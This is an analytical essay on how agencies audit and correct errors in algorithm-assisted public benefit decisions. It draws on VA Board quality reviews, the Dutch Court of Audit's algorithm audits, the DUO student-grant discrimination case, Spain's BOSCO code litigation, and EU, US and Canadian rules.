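A planted error is a test case with a known mistake that the agency slips into an official's ordinary work. The share that officials catch directly measures their detection rate for that kind of mistake.

Airport security uses the same idea. Software adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test. This measures screeners' attention and may also help them find real weapons, because they see weapons on the screen more often.

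The comparison with benefit decisions is imperfect, because a screener looks for a visible object in one picture, whereas an official may have to open a long medical record to discover that a summary has left out a diagnosis. To measure how well officials detect subtle errors, an agency has to plant subtle ones, such as a plausible summary with one important document missing, rather than something much easier to detect, such as an impossible date. It also has to make sure that no test decision reaches a real claimant. To find out whether the tests also improve officials' work on real files, the agency could give the tests to a random half of its staff and compare the errors that each half misses in those files.

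Agencies can also check how quickly officials accept recommendations. A routine count of approvals might have drawn attention to VA's "blind" approvals before the hotline tip did, since anyone who approves 300 decisions in an eight-hour day has an average of 96 seconds for each.

How quickly an official approves a case is, by itself, weak evidence of how carefully they reviewed it. A simple claim may need only a minute, and an official who takes an hour may not have spent it on the file. A fairer check is to have reviewers re-decide random samples of quick and slow approvals from files of similar length and difficulty. If the quick approvals contain more errors, the agency has a reason to act. A minimum time for each case would be a poor remedy, because officials could meet it by waiting before they approve.

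### The experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Some of the best evidence on whether a standing programme reduces errors comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals. For nearly 15 years, a team of full-time staff attorneys at the Board reviewed a random 5–10% of its judges' draft opinions. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum so that the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme's stated aims were to measure accuracy and reduce reversals on appeal.

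In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) realised that this was a natural experiment, because random selection made the reviewed and unreviewed drafts alike on average. If the reviews worked, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, or the court above the Board should have overturned or returned fewer of them.

The researchers compared the two groups using internal data on nearly 600,000 cases. The programme had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. Their estimates were precise, so a shortage of cases does not explain the result.

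Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because its measure of accuracy worked against correcting errors. Each error a reviewer recorded could help one veteran but lowered the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress and the public. For more than a decade, that rate was between 91% and 95%. According to Stanford News, the Board achieved it by counting errors in an extremely deferential way. When veterans appealed decisions that reviewers had passed, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. David Ames, a co-author who had once run the review office, called the accuracy rate "an essentially arbitrary number".

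A rough calculation shows how much lenient reviewing limits the possible benefit. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 drafts and object to 60, and judges correct all 60 perfectly. Without the reviews, veterans would have appealed 80 of the 1,000 decisions and the court would have returned 60. If the corrected drafts were no more likely than others to end up in court, the corrections would prevent only about four of the court's 60 returns.

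The three-quarters figure covers only decisions that veterans appealed, so it is not an error rate for all the Board's decisions. Because the experiment compared reviewed with unreviewed drafts, it would miss any improvement across all judges that came from training based on the reviews or from a general fear of being reviewed. It would also miss corrections to decisions that wrongly favoured a veteran, who would have had no reason to appeal.

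The finding also applies to software, except that programmers can correct an error for everyone once reviewers trace it to a line of code. A memorandum to a judge corrects only one opinion, and the judge may make the same mistake again. But programmers can correct a software error only if reviewers record it, and an agency that advertises its software's accuracy has the same reason as the Board to overlook it.

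### GAO's later review and the Board's response

Several of these problems remained in 2023. Curda's (2023) GAO testimony to Congress, *Board of Veterans' Appeals Should Address Gaps in Its Quality Assurance Process*, described reviewers who counted only errors they considered "undebatable". They could tell a judge about an error only if a majority of the review attorneys and the head of their office agreed.

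In fiscal year 2022, the reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the Board's newer appeals process. This gave an accuracy rate of 91.9%, just below the 92% target. GAO estimated that veterans might have received up to 2,220 decisions with errors. It could not give a firmer number, partly because judges were free to ignore the reviewers' corrections and the Board did not check whether the corrections had been made. The court, meanwhile, was returning all or part of more than 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed.

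The Board's calculation of its accuracy rate was itself unreliable. One official did it alone, without written procedures, and the Board had lost the original error data for 2019 and 2020. Officials also could not explain why one kind of mistake, deciding issues outside the Board's jurisdiction, had fallen from about 20% of errors to 4%. Without an explanation, the Board could not tell whether its training had worked or its reviewers had become more lenient.

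GAO once had the opposite concern, and its *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) concluded that the Board understated its accuracy. An accuracy rate depends heavily on which errors are counted, so it means little without a definition of what counts as an error.

In its response to the 2023 review, the Board argued that returned cases are a poor measure of quality, because most result from agreements between the veteran's lawyer and VA's, which a court clerk processes without a judge's ruling. It also pointed out that the court reverses only one or two dozen of the 7,000 to 9,000 appeals it receives each year, and that veterans appeal fewer than 8% of the Board's decisions.

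The first argument has some force, because about three-quarters of the recorded reasons for returning cases concerned inadequate explanations, and a poorly explained decision may still be right. But court officials told GAO that the agreements generally involve an admission that VA made an error or needs more information. The low appeal rate is much weaker evidence, since many veterans who receive a wrong decision never appeal.

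The Board accepted three of GAO's four recommendations, two of them only in principle. It rejected the fourth, to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, as a threat to judicial independence. GAO replied that a study would not force any judge to change a decision. The study could reveal that some judges misunderstood a rule, and judicial independence does not protect that kind of error.

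According to GAO's record of its recommendations, by July 2025 the Board had adopted written procedures, had a second official certifying the calculations, and was asking judges whether they would correct each error. It had also renamed the "accuracy rate" the "quality assurance rate". GAO closed two recommendations, but the work on the causes of common errors and the consistency study remained open. Because the Board's new "compliance rate" counts judges who report that they have corrected or will correct an error, someone would still have to read the final decisions to confirm the corrections.

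### Peer review among food inspectors

A randomised trial in Washington State, reported in *Does peer review work?* (Ho, 2017), had a more encouraging result. Ho worked with the health department for Seattle and King County, which randomly assigned half of its food safety inspectors to peer review. According to Stanford Law School, each of these inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading inspections but scored violations independently.

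The inspectors looked at the same kitchens but disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. They discussed the differences, and the department used weekly meetings to identify confusing rules and write guidance.

Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that the two groups had carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to record 17–19% more violations. Stanford Lawyer explained that peer review also appeared to make inspectors more consistent, because the increase came from those who had previously been reluctant to cite violations. King County later made peer review standard practice.

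The rise in violations is less informative than the gain in consistency, because inspectors who record more violations may be either finding real hazards or being too strict. Ho, Marcus and Ray warn that peers may also agree on a mistaken reading of policy and approve one another's errors.

Several differences might explain why peer review changed behaviour when the Board's reviews did not. The inspectors judged the same evidence independently, whereas the Board's attorneys read a finished draft. The inspectors also discussed their disagreements within days and had no published accuracy rate to protect. But the studies measured different outcomes in different kinds of work, so they can't show which of these differences mattered. An agency could adapt the method to software by having pairs of officials decide cases blind and then discuss where they differ from each other and from the system.

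### A simulation of AI checks on food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. This rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by total benefits. Some states could owe more than a billion dollars a year, so they have a strong incentive to check cases before paying.

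*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, November 2026) simulated two ways of directing these checks. In the first, a statistical score identifies cases likely to contain an error, and reviewers search them. In the second, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies. A combined approach has reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

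The main assumptions were:

| | Risk score | AI flag |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time for one check | 10 minutes per part of the case | 5 minutes per flag |
| Chance that a check corrects an error that is present | 50% | 80% |
| Detectable errors that produce a flag | Not applicable | 80% |
| Flags that point to a real error | Not applicable | 80% |

Under these assumptions, 100 detectable errors would produce 80 correct flags and 20 false ones. Reviewers would spend 500 minutes on the 100 flags and correct 64 errors, or about eight minutes per correction. If they instead made 100 ordinary checks, and 20 of the parts they checked contained an error (the 20 is an invented figure), they would spend 1,000 minutes and correct ten errors, or 100 minutes per correction. The advantage of flags therefore comes largely from the assumptions about how accurate they are and how quickly people can check them.

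Chohlas-Wood treated an error as detectable if its recorded cause would usually leave a trace in the file. Detectable errors included mistyped wages, arithmetic mistakes, programming errors, misapplied policies and information that the applicant had reported but the agency had ignored. The definition excluded income from a job the applicant never mentioned and false information from a third party, because the model would have no document to compare with the claim.

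Of the 48 states and the federal district in the simulation, 27 started with an error rate of at least 6%:

| Approach | Brought below 6%, out of 27 |
|---|---:|
| AI flags alone | 19 |
| Risk scores alone | 25 |
| Combined | 26 |

In the 25 places where both risk scores alone and the combined approach reached the target, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time as the combined approach. California could reach the target with flags alone, using roughly a tenth of the staff time that risk scores required. In Massachusetts, flags alone were not enough because reviewers ran out of detectable errors before the error rate fell to the target.

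Chohlas-Wood also varied the assumptions. Flags alone succeeded in between 14 and all 27 places, depending on which errors the AI could detect. If ordinary checks corrected 80% of errors instead of 50%, the cost ratio fell from about seven to 2.8. The combined approach remained cheaper in most places under every alternative Chohlas-Wood tested.

These results come from a simulation in which no language model read a case file. Chohlas-Wood took errors that government auditors had already found in SNAP cases, randomly removed some to represent missed errors, and added false alarms. The 80% detection, precision and correction rates were inputs to the simulation, so it can't be evidence that a real system would achieve them.

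For subtle errors, the most important assumption is that the AI detects each error independently. A real model that handled a deduction incorrectly might miss the same mistake in thousands of cases. If the agency's written instructions misstated the law, a model that followed them would not flag the resulting errors. The simulation also uses records of households that received benefits, so it can't show whether the checks would prevent wrongful refusals.

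The assumed time for ordinary checks also looks high. The study cites a state whose experienced staff checked earned and unearned income in under five minutes, while the simulation allows 20 minutes for those two parts. Halving the time for every ordinary check reduced the cost ratio to 3.5. The costs exclude building the software and correcting the errors it finds. Chohlas-Wood recommends comparing real AI flags with independent human assessments, then running pilots in normal work.

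### An illustrative programme for 100,000 decisions a year

The following design is illustrative, and its numbers are assumed. An agency makes 100,000 decisions a year with the help of software. Before any extra checks, 4,000 of them are wrong, and half of those errors are visible in the file. Reviewers need two hours to decide a case from scratch.

| Part | Work in a year | Hours |
|---|---|---:|
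| Random review | 1,200 decisions | 2,400 |
| Second, independent reviewer | 200 of the same decisions | 400 |
| Targeted review | 600 decisions | 1,200 |
| Automated flags | 2,000 flags, five minutes each | 167 |
| Planted errors | 500 tests, one hour each to prepare and handle | 500 |
| Reports, appeals and monitoring | One full-time analyst | 1,600 |
| Total | | 6,267 |

This would take about four full-time staff. At $40 an hour, the rate in the SNAP simulation, it would cost about $250,000, or $2.50 per decision, plus software and the correction of errors.

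If the flags performed as well as Chohlas-Wood assumed, they would find 1,600 of the 2,000 visible errors, and reviewers would correct 1,280. That would leave 2,720 wrong decisions, or 2.7%. The agency should draw its random sample after these corrections, because it wants to know how many errors still reach people. In a sample of 1,200 decisions, reviewers would expect to find about 33 errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.8% to 3.6% for the error rate. Each month's 100 decisions would contain only about three errors, so the agency should publish a yearly rate and treat the monthly results as leads to investigate.

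Now suppose a fault affects only the 1,000 people who moved house during the year, and the software gets 100 of their decisions wrong. The random sample has about a 70% chance of including at least one of these errors, but one is rarely enough to reveal a pattern. If a claimant's complaint or a cluster of appeals leads the analyst to the group, reviewing 100 of its cases should uncover about ten errors. Engineers could then look for the cause, and the agency could re-examine all 1,000 cases.

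Each of 100 officials would receive five of the 500 planted errors. If the officials caught 300, their detection rate would be 60%, give or take four percentage points. Five tests per person are too few to judge an individual.

To avoid the Board's mistake, reviewers would record debatable errors in a separate category instead of leaving them out, and the analyst would read a sample of supposedly corrected decisions to see whether anyone had changed them.

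The agency should also test whether the flags work. It could switch them off for a random half of cases and compare the overall error rates, but it would need about 3,100 reviews in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the assumed improvement. Those reviews would take about 12,400 hours, twice the work of the entire programme. A smaller test would hide a random half of the flags from officials. Reviewers would then re-decide 100 cases with a hidden flag and 100 with a visible one, using a third of the targeted reviews. Under the assumptions above, about 80 of the first group and 16 of the second would still contain the flagged error. The agency would correct all of these errors before sending any letters, and it would have measured the precision and correction rates that the simulation assumed.

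## Who audits, with what powers, and what follows

An agency that runs its own quality programme chooses what to check and how much to publish. Outside auditors have less reason to want good results, but they may be unable to examine how the system works or make the agency correct it. What an auditor can achieve depends on its independence, access and expertise, and on its powers to publish findings and compel corrections.

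### Types of auditor

The table shows typical arrangements, which vary between countries.

| Auditor | Independence | Access | Expertise | Power to publish | Power to compel a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Works for the agency | Usually full | Knows the system and its staff | Agency decides | None, but managers can act at once |
| Hired firm | Client chooses and pays it | Set by contract | Depends on the team | Client usually decides | None |
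| Inspector general | Separate office within a department | Broad legal right | Strong on the programme, sometimes weaker on software | Yes | None |
| National audit office | Separate from the government | Broad legal right | Strong on controls and spending | Yes | None |
| Data-protection authority | Independent regulator | Can demand data and documents | Privacy law | Yes | Can ban a use of personal data |
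| Equality or rights body | Varies | Often what the agency supplies | Discrimination law | Yes | Varies |
| Researcher or journalist | Separate from the agency, but may depend on a funder | Public records, leaks and what the agency shares | Varies widely | Yes | None |
| Litigant | Has a personal stake | What the court orders | Lawyers and expert witnesses | Evidence often becomes public | Through a court order |

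Internal teams can examine a system before it affects anyone. Verma and colleagues point out that an external audit after launch may come too late to prevent harm. But they note that organisations rarely share the results of internal audits, and that outsiders tend not to see these audits as independent.

An audit's funder can limit what it examines without influencing its conclusions. The funding conditions for Galdón-Clavell's audit of Barcelona's employment agency limited it to bias and fairness. She identified privacy and governance as possible risks but could not assess them in the same depth.

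A body may also be independent of an agency but rely on the agency's evidence. In August 2026, the IMA, a British monitor of the rights of European citizens, published its decision on a machine-learning model that the Department for Work and Pensions uses on claims for benefit advances (IMA, 2026). It was satisfied that the department had effective safeguards against unnecessary bias. The monitor had discussed the department's own fairness assessment with officials and drawn on assurances from other organisations. This can be a sensible use of a small staff, but if several bodies rely on one assessment, they may all repeat its mistakes.

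### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's national audit office, worked with government organisations to write basic requirements for algorithms, because the government had none. The requirements cover governance, the model and its data, privacy, and the security of the computer systems. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the office applied these requirements to nine algorithms chosen for their effect on the public, their risk and their variety.

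| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decides whether some applicants are medically fit to drive | Met the requirements |
| Fines collection agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle owners | Met the requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Helps check benefit payments | Met the requirements |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Screens businesses' claims for Covid-19 support | Weak IT controls |
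| Tax administration's benefits department | Awards housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Weak IT controls |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Several weaknesses |
| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Several weaknesses |
| Migration directorate | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Several weaknesses |

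The full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst*, describes how organisations that process data in bulk often rely on error messages and assume that the algorithm is working correctly if none appear. This can let subtle errors persist, because a program can drop a person from a batch or apply the wrong rule without producing an error message. The auditors recommended comparing what goes into an algorithm with what comes out, which some organisations did not do.

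The Covid-19 scheme had a similar gap. Its algorithm approved low-risk claims automatically, and businesses received the money within five days. Officials handled the other claims, with notes from the algorithm about what to look for. The agency used its experience to improve later versions but did not analyse differences between what businesses claimed and what they received, so the auditors could not tell whether it had granted and refused claims correctly.

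This audit assessed how well organisations controlled their risks. It did not estimate error rates. An organisation with weak IT controls might still make few wrong decisions, although poor control over who can change the code makes errors harder to trace. Six of the nine organisations did not know whether only the right employees had access to the algorithm and its data.

The auditors generally had good technical access. They saw the models in use and could explain in outline how they worked. The main exception was the passport-photo checker. An outside supplier had developed it, and the identity office's contract had no clear terms on the algorithm. The office did not know which variables the software used and could not check whether it still worked as intended. If the software rejected photographs of people from some countries more often, the office would have struggled to find out.

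Most organisations did not check for bias. The auditors noted that the algorithms at six of them did not use variables such as nationality or obvious substitutes for it. That gives some reassurance about direct discrimination, but the student-grant case soon showed that ordinary-looking variables can also lead to discriminatory results.

The auditors had also hoped to examine a risk model that the benefits department had used since 2013 to choose applications for manual checks. The department had stopped using it in July 2020 because it did not comply with data-protection law. The Dutch data-protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. The Court of Audit acknowledged that the department needed more staff to check applications without the model.

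### The Court of Audit's later work

The court next asked 70 government organisations about their use of AI, and they reported 433 systems. The organisations had not weighed the risks and benefits of more than half, and only 5% of the systems appeared in the public algorithm register, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). The auditors also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The survey excluded employees' informal use of tools such as ChatGPT, NL Times (2024) reported, so actual use was probably greater.

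The court also examines individual algorithms, usually three a year, according to a letter to parliament from the Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025), the junior minister responsible for digital government. At that rate, the court would need well over a century to examine all 433 systems once, so its choice of systems matters a great deal.

Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek ministerie van SZW*, an audit of the social affairs ministry's 2024 accounts, examined a risk scan at UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency. People generally can't receive unemployment benefit if they lost their job through their own fault, for example by resigning. Since 2022, UWV has used the scan to pick out applications to investigate, based on details such as work history and earlier claims. The audit tested whether UWV controlled 55 risks.

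UWV already had a strong method of checking the scan. The scan selects about 70% of the files that officials investigate, and the other 30% are a random sample. The officials do not know which is which, so a high score can't influence their judgement. They found fault in 17% of the files the scan selected and 5.5% of the random ones.

The comparison shows that the scan is useful, although 83% of the people it selected went through an investigation that found no fault. UWV estimated that the work would take about 145 full-time staff with the scan, and at least 1,600 if officials investigated every application. UWV tested the scan for indirect discrimination by age and sex, but not yet by race or nationality. It had started a pilot with the national statistics office and an economic research agency to find out how to test for those.

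Police records were much less useful. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, an audit of the justice ministry's 2025 accounts, examined how a motorway patrol team used iTrechter, software that searches data from sources such as number-plate cameras for patterns that may indicate crime. When the software reports a match, officers decide whether to act on it. The police did not record what the team's matches led to, so nobody could calculate how many matches officers had followed up or how many had been useful.

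The police at least partly controlled most of the 48 risks that the auditors checked. For instance, a prosecutor must approve each search pattern, and it expires within a year. But the police had not carried out a legally required data-protection assessment. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer over het Verantwoordingsonderzoek 2025* (2026), which answers questions from parliament, adds that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination. For about half of the patterns the auditors examined, the police had not explicitly justified their need for the personal data.

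The auditors could not always confirm that iTrechter was secure. Parts of it were so old that the police could not show they had applied normal protections, and a right of access is of limited help to auditors when an agency has not kept such evidence.

### The Dutch student-grant audit

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, paid students who lived away from home about €200 a month more than those who lived with their parents. To find students who falsely claimed to have moved out, it calculated a risk score from type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents received higher scores.

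DUO applied the score to more than 350,000 students from 2012 to 2023, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025). The score did not include ethnicity, but the characteristics it used together put students with a non-European migration background at a disadvantage. This is indirect discrimination, which EU law allows only if the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

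An official with one student's file would have had little chance of noticing this. But Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling* reported that two lawyers and a student had warned DUO about possible ethnic profiling, although the agency had said it had never received such a warning.

Journalists then looked for a pattern by approaching 70 lawyers, 32 of whom gave them information about 376 court cases. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases*, the lawyers said that the student had a migrant background in 367 of these, or 98%. The survey covered only students who had gone to court and relied on their lawyers' reports. It couldn't show how much more often DUO selected students with a migrant background, but the result was lopsided enough to justify investigating that question.

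The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, halted the algorithm and commissioned an investigation. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that PwC, which carried it out, concluded that the checks had indirectly discriminated against students from ethnic minorities. At that stage the investigators had to work from surnames and estimates, because nobody had given them figures on students' backgrounds.

Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, later supplied those figures to Algorithm Audit, a non-governmental organisation. They came as group totals, so the auditors did not need to know any individual student's background. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), the figures showed that even among students with low risk scores, those of non-European descent received more home visits than others. The score therefore can't explain the whole disparity.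 DUO's investigators decided whom to visit, so a new score alone might not have made the checks fair.

Auditors often can't get such figures, because European privacy law restricts the use of data about ethnicity. Holstege and colleagues tested a method that does without them, using records of nearly 299,000 students from 2014 and 2019:

1. Put all the students in one group.
2. Find the group in which the outcome, here a "high risk" label, varies most.
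3. Split that group in two according to students' characteristics.
4. Repeat the last two steps a set number of times.
5. Use data held back from the first four steps to test whether the group with the most unusual result really differs from everyone else.

The held-back data matter because anyone who searches through enough groups will eventually find one that looks unusual by chance. The researchers also adjusted the statistical test for the number of groups.

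The group with the greatest disadvantage contained more vocational students and more who lived near their parents. The official figures showed the same pattern among students with a non-European background. But an auditor could have predicted most of this by reading DUO's rules, which assigned higher scores for these characteristics. The researchers needed the official figures to find the connection with migration background. The method would probably be more useful for a complicated model whose rules nobody can read. Holstege and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for experts, who would then have to judge whether a difference is unfair.

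### BOSCO and the fight for source code

Spain offers a discount on electricity bills to low-income and other vulnerable households. Suppliers use BOSCO, a piece of government software, to check who qualifies. Civio, an organisation that investigates Spanish public bodies, had built an online guide to the discount and heard from people who seemed eligible but had been turned down.

In 2018, Civio asked the government for BOSCO's technical specifications, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the release of the specifications and tests but not the code. Civio compared the test cases with the law and found that the program refused some people who were entitled to the discount, including some widowed pensioners.

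This was possible because eligibility for the discount depends on written rules, so an outsider could work out the right answer to a test case and compare it with the program's. But the tests couldn't show how many real households had lost money, or whether the code contained mistakes that no test case covered.

Civio sued for BOSCO's code. Two courts ruled against it, but in September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to provide access. The government had argued that disclosure would infringe intellectual property and endanger security, but the court decided that these interests did not justify withholding the code in this case. The litigation took about six years, during which BOSCO continued to decide who received the discount.

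### The dispute over access

Agencies have several reasons to keep software secret. Publishing the code may help attackers find weaknesses, and publishing how a fraud score is calculated may help people evade detection. If DUO had announced that living near one's parents raised the risk score, a dishonest student could have registered at a friend's address farther away. Suppliers also fear that competitors will copy their work.

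These objections are stronger for some systems than for others. BOSCO applies eligibility rules that are already public, so a dishonest applicant could learn little from it. The commercial argument is also weak when the government owns the software. Fraud scores are a harder case because secrecy may make them more effective but also keeps people from noticing discrimination. UWV takes a middle course by listing its scan in the public register and explaining on its website how the scan works.

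An agency can also give auditors confidential access without publishing everything. The Algemene Rekenkamer cites research which found that Dutch citizens have relatively little interest in technical details and mainly want to know about privacy, human control and why the algorithm is used. Auditors need the technical details. But confidential access for official auditors would not have helped Civio, which found BOSCO's errors because people who had lost the discount came to it.

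An agency can't share information that only its supplier has, as with Barcelona's recruitment platform. The Court of Audit's solution is to settle access and monitoring in the contract. This is much easier before the purchase, when the agency can still choose another supplier.

### Legal duties in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, including many that decide on public benefits, to manage risks, test for accuracy, keep records and monitor performance after launch. Public bodies that use these systems will have to monitor them, assign competent people to oversee them and assess their effect on fundamental rights. An agreement in May 2026 postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Galdón-Clavell. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025.

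Even when the duties take effect, Article 43 of the Act will let developers of most high-risk systems, including those for benefits, assess their own compliance. The Act requires outside assessment mainly for biometric systems such as facial recognition. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can demand the documentation that the Act requires, and can ask a regulator to arrange tests if it is not enough.

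The Act may also not cover simple software, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. That description seems to fit BOSCO and perhaps DUO's score, although Holstege and colleagues list the Act among the laws that prohibit DUO's kind of risk profiling. Data-protection and discrimination law apply to such systems regardless.

In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, set requirements for federal agencies that use high-impact AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor it, train its operators, and give people a way to appeal. If an agency can't see a supplier's code or data, it must test the system another way, for instance by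 submitting cases and examining the outputs.

The memorandum requires an independent review of the impact assessment, but the reviewer can be an employee of the same agency who did not help develop the system. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. They must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

Compliance seems to be uneven. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, September 2026) covered a report on the US Internal Revenue Service, which had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. Without these assessments, officials know less about where to look for wrong tax decisions, although the agency may not have made any.

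Canada goes further in requiring outside expertise. Under the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department assigns each system one of four impact levels. Above the lowest level, it must have qualified experts review the system, and must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. The experts can come from another government body, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a specialist firm. The department must also test its data for unintended bias and monitor the system's results.

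Peer review of this kind could catch a misread law or an unsuitable test before anyone receives a decision. But the department chooses the reviewer, and the directive doesn't require it to follow the reviewer's advice. A review before launch also can't catch errors that arise later from new data or a change in the law.

### Green's case for institutional oversight

These rules all rely partly on an official to oversee the system. Green found little evidence that officials can do this reliably, and wants to move the main responsibility from the individual to the institution.

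Before public approval, he would require a written justification, which must also show that the algorithm improves officials' decisions. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, does not suit the task or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a person in charge.

The main advantage of Green's approach is that the agency would have to provide the evidence. At present, a person who receives a wrong decision often has to prove that the software is at fault without having access to it. The approach would also make it harder for managers to buy a poor system and then blame the staff who use it.

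Public approval offers less protection when a system is popular. In 2018, after Dutch media repeatedly reported unemployment benefit fraud, the minister told UWV to adopt the risk-based approach that led to its scan. Voters worried about fraud may approve a system that mostly inconveniences other people. DUO's three characteristics could also have looked reasonable in a written justification if nobody had asked for the figures on migration background.

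Approval before launch is also not enough by itself. Amsterdam's welfare model passed its early tests but failed in a live pilot. Green's proposal would work better if approval expired after a fixed period and the agency had to present new results to renew it. Renewal would take time and money, so it makes most sense for systems that can take away somebody's income, home or liberty.

### From findings to repairs

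An audit helps people who received wrong decisions only if the agency then fixes the fault, finds everyone it affected, corrects the past decisions and retests the system.

Most auditors can only recommend these steps. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in 2023 that 71% of its recommendations had led to action by a minister, but action can mean anything from a new policy to a full repair. When members of parliament asked in 2026 how to improve oversight of the justice ministry's computer security, the court replied that it was up to parliament to question the minister about progress. The court had published six reports on how ministries follow its recommendations, but in 2025 it kept the results in an internal database (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2025). This makes it harder for outsiders to see which recommendations ministers have ignored.

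After the 2022 audit, the junior minister for digital affairs promised to correct the shortcomings. She asked the responsible organisations' own technology and privacy officers whether they could safely keep using the six algorithms that had failed. Their answers satisfied her, so the algorithms stayed in use. This was defensible, because stopping a pension or housing-benefit system would have harmed the people waiting for money, but it left the judgement to officials from the organisations that had failed the audit. The Netherlands Court of Audit, in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), called the replies of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with the minister's intentions. NL Times reported that the police have since discontinued their crime-forecasting system.

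The BOSCO judgment gave Civio access to the code but did not reopen anybody's application. To correct past decisions, the government would have to fix the program, rerun the old applications and pay the people it had wrongly refused. It could do this without waiting for complaints if it had kept the records.

VA had still not finished correcting its automated death benefits in August 2026. The Dutch government did more for students. It stopped using the score in 2023, apologised in 2024 and decided to refund about 10,000 people for all fines and reclaimed grants since 2012. Delta's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years* put the cost at €61 million, with €47 million for the students, an average of about €4,700 each, and €14 million for carrying out the refunds.

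Refunding everyone spared the government from deciding 10,000 cases again on poor evidence. Some of the fines had rested on brief conversations with neighbours, and many students would have struggled to prove where they had lived a decade earlier. Some students who had broken the rules will also get their money back, but this seems acceptable, since a case-by-case review would have taken longer and put the burden of DUO's mistakes on the students.

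Payment was still slow. The ministry began with €200,000 for several dozen students before the Senate had formally approved the scheme, according to Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO*.

The refunds also left out students whom DUO had investigated but not fined, some of whom had gone through a discriminatory home visit. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* reported that the government later set aside another €80 million to pay up to €2,000 each to students who had experienced such checks. That would cover 40,000 payments at the maximum rate, four times the number of students who had been due a refund.

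To complete the last step, DUO would have to test whatever method it now uses to select students, including the choices its investigators make. Statistics Netherlands has shown that it can provide the figures without revealing anyone's background, so DUO could repeat the comparison every year.
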